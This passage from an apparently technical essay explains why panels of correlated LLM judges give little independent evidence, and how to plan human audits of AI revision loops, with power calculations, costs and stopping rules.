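For Wang and colleagues, the extra training lengthened each training step by only 26% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for a larger one. Collecting the critiques costs more, and people can only write about the flaws they notice. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters working alone found only 27% of the planted flaws, so a judge trained on such critiques would learn to overlook many of the same flaws.

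### Panels of judges

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out when averaging several judges helps correct their mistakes. Suppose each judge's error on a text is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for every judge and $u_j$ is particular to judge $j$. Averaging many judges cancels out the $u_j$, but $c$ remains no matter how many judges there are.

If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average of $k$ judges has an error variance of

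$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Statisticians call the factor $1+(k-1)r$ the design effect. For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, it is 3.4, so the error variance of their average is $3.4/5 = 0.68$ times that of one judge. This is equivalent to averaging $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent judges.

| Number of judges | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
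| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In the earlier example of choosing the best of five revisions, one judge with $\sigma_H = \sigma_B = 1$ raised the human score by 0.82 points. Five independent judges would raise it by 1.06 points, and five judges with a correlation of 0.6 would raise it by 0.90.

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the shared error, because $c$ moves all their scores together. If five judges each give the summary with the torchlit castle an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 4 and all five overrated it by four points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so an outside measure of quality is needed.

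Human ratings have errors too, and these make the judges look more alike. Suppose each judge's error is calculated by subtracting a human rating from the judge's score. If the judges' errors are independent and both the judges and the human rating have an error variance of 1, every calculated error includes the same human mistake. The judges' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, which makes five independent judges look equivalent to only 1.7. Using two separate groups of human raters can fix this if the groups' mistakes are unrelated, because the two sets of differences then share only the judges' real errors.

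In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 reward models when measured against another model. In another test, five judges each scored 32 attempts at school mathematics problems by a very weak model. The attempt with the highest average score was correct on 10% of problems, while a perfect judge would have picked a correct attempt on about 37%. The five judges together beat the average single judge by 2.8 points, and no more sophisticated weighting clearly beat the plain average.

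*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better human data, with 100 people labelling how the sentences in each pair relate. Nine models from seven families judged the same pairs. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs in the main dataset.

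A panel of judges mainly protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Finding the best one requires human labels, and a developer who has them may not need the panel.

### Auditing the loop with people

An audit can reveal errors that every judge shares, because people compare the texts themselves. It should start with a random sample of the prompts that the loop handles in use, without regard to the judge's scores. For each prompt, the developer needs three texts:

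- The first draft.
- The final revision that the loop would deliver.
- A direct revision of that draft, with as many attempts as the loop had.

Raters then compare the final revision with the draft, and other raters compare it with the direct revision. The comparisons should be blind and in random order. If the task has a source document, raters need the document and time to read it. A few specialists should check facts separately.

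*Trace2Eval* (2026) tests coding agents by comparing two revisions of an agent's first result, one made with feedback from a rubric and a control made with only the original request. Judge agents score the results, so a developer would still need to have people compare them.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest gain that matters. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and no ties, the numbers are roughly these:

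| True win rate | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 |
| 65% | 85 | 115 |
| 70% | 47 | 61 |

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of comparisons needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference: $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the win rate minus one half. Halving $\delta$ therefore roughly quadruples the sample. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the sample size calculated in advance was about 114 comparisons for a win rate of 65%.

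Few human tests of revision have close to 780 pairs. The test of children's stories had 40. If the true win rate were 55%, a test of that size would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it. To reach significance, it would need at least 27 wins, which is a win rate of 67.5%. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it.

With 100 comparisons, the chance of detecting a 55% win rate is only about 15%. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that the median number of texts in human evaluations of generated text was 100. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had already found that most human evaluations in language research had too few texts or raters.

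Small samples can be enough when the difference being measured is large. The Self-Refine comparison used 150 examples per task, which was enough because its margins over the first draft were wide. The gain from a critique over a direct revision is likely to be much smaller, so a null result from 40 or 100 pairs would be almost no evidence about whether the critique helps.

Ties and repeated ratings further increase the number of comparisons needed. If 43% of comparisons end in a tie, as with the acronyms, getting 780 clear choices takes about 1,400 comparisons. If ten people rate each of 78 pairs, the 780 ratings aren't independent, because all ten people rating a pair are reacting to the same two texts. The design effect applies to people too, so with a correlation of 0.3 between raters, those 780 ratings are equivalent to about 210 independent ones.

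Lee recommends using a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the margin, then calculating the sample size from that estimate. I think the pilot is too noisy for this. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 comparisons leads to a planned sample of 731. But the 95% interval for that win rate is about 42% to 70%, so the study could need as few as 66 comparisons, or there could be no gain to find. It is safer to decide in advance how large a gain would justify using the loop.

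A ten-minute comparison costs about $4.20 at the $25 an hour that Pan and colleagues paid, so 780 comparisons cost about $3,250. Comparing the final revision with both the draft and the direct revision doubles that cost. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half if it is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

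### When to stop revising

Where a tool can check the result, revision can stop once the result passes. Li and Shi's loop, for example, never revised a program that had already passed its tests. For most writing, a panel of people can't judge every draft, so the practical rule is to run a fixed number of rounds that an audit has shown to be worthwhile.

To find that number, raters compare each round's text with the previous round's. Here is an invented audit with 800 comparisons per round:

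| Round | Change in the judge's score | Human win rate against the previous version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 68% (65–71%) |
| 2 | +0.8 | 55% (52–58%) |
| 3 | +0.7 | 51% (48–54%) |

The human scores support stopping after round 2, although the judge's scores do not. The third round may help slightly, but its win rate is unlikely to be above 54%. If a round needs a win rate of at least 55% to be worthwhile, the loop should stop at two. With only 40 comparisons, the interval for the third round would run from about 36% to 66%, which is too wide for the audit to settle the question.

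At $4.20 a comparison, this audit costs about $10,000. If a critique and a rewrite together cost 2 cents, a third round on a million texts would cost $20,000, so the audit would pay for itself at that scale. A developer with a few thousand texts would do better to run one round, or just a direct revision, and pay people to read some of the results.

A few badly damaged texts may barely change the win rate, so raters should also mark serious new errors, and the developer should set a limit on those errors before the audit begins.

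The developer also needs to fix the sample size in advance. If they check after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, a round with no effect will appear significant about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Picking the best of several rounds also tends to overstate its gain (the winner's curse), so a new sample should confirm it. The result holds only for the models, prompts and kinds of text in the audit, and a developer who changes the judge or the reviser has to repeat the audit.
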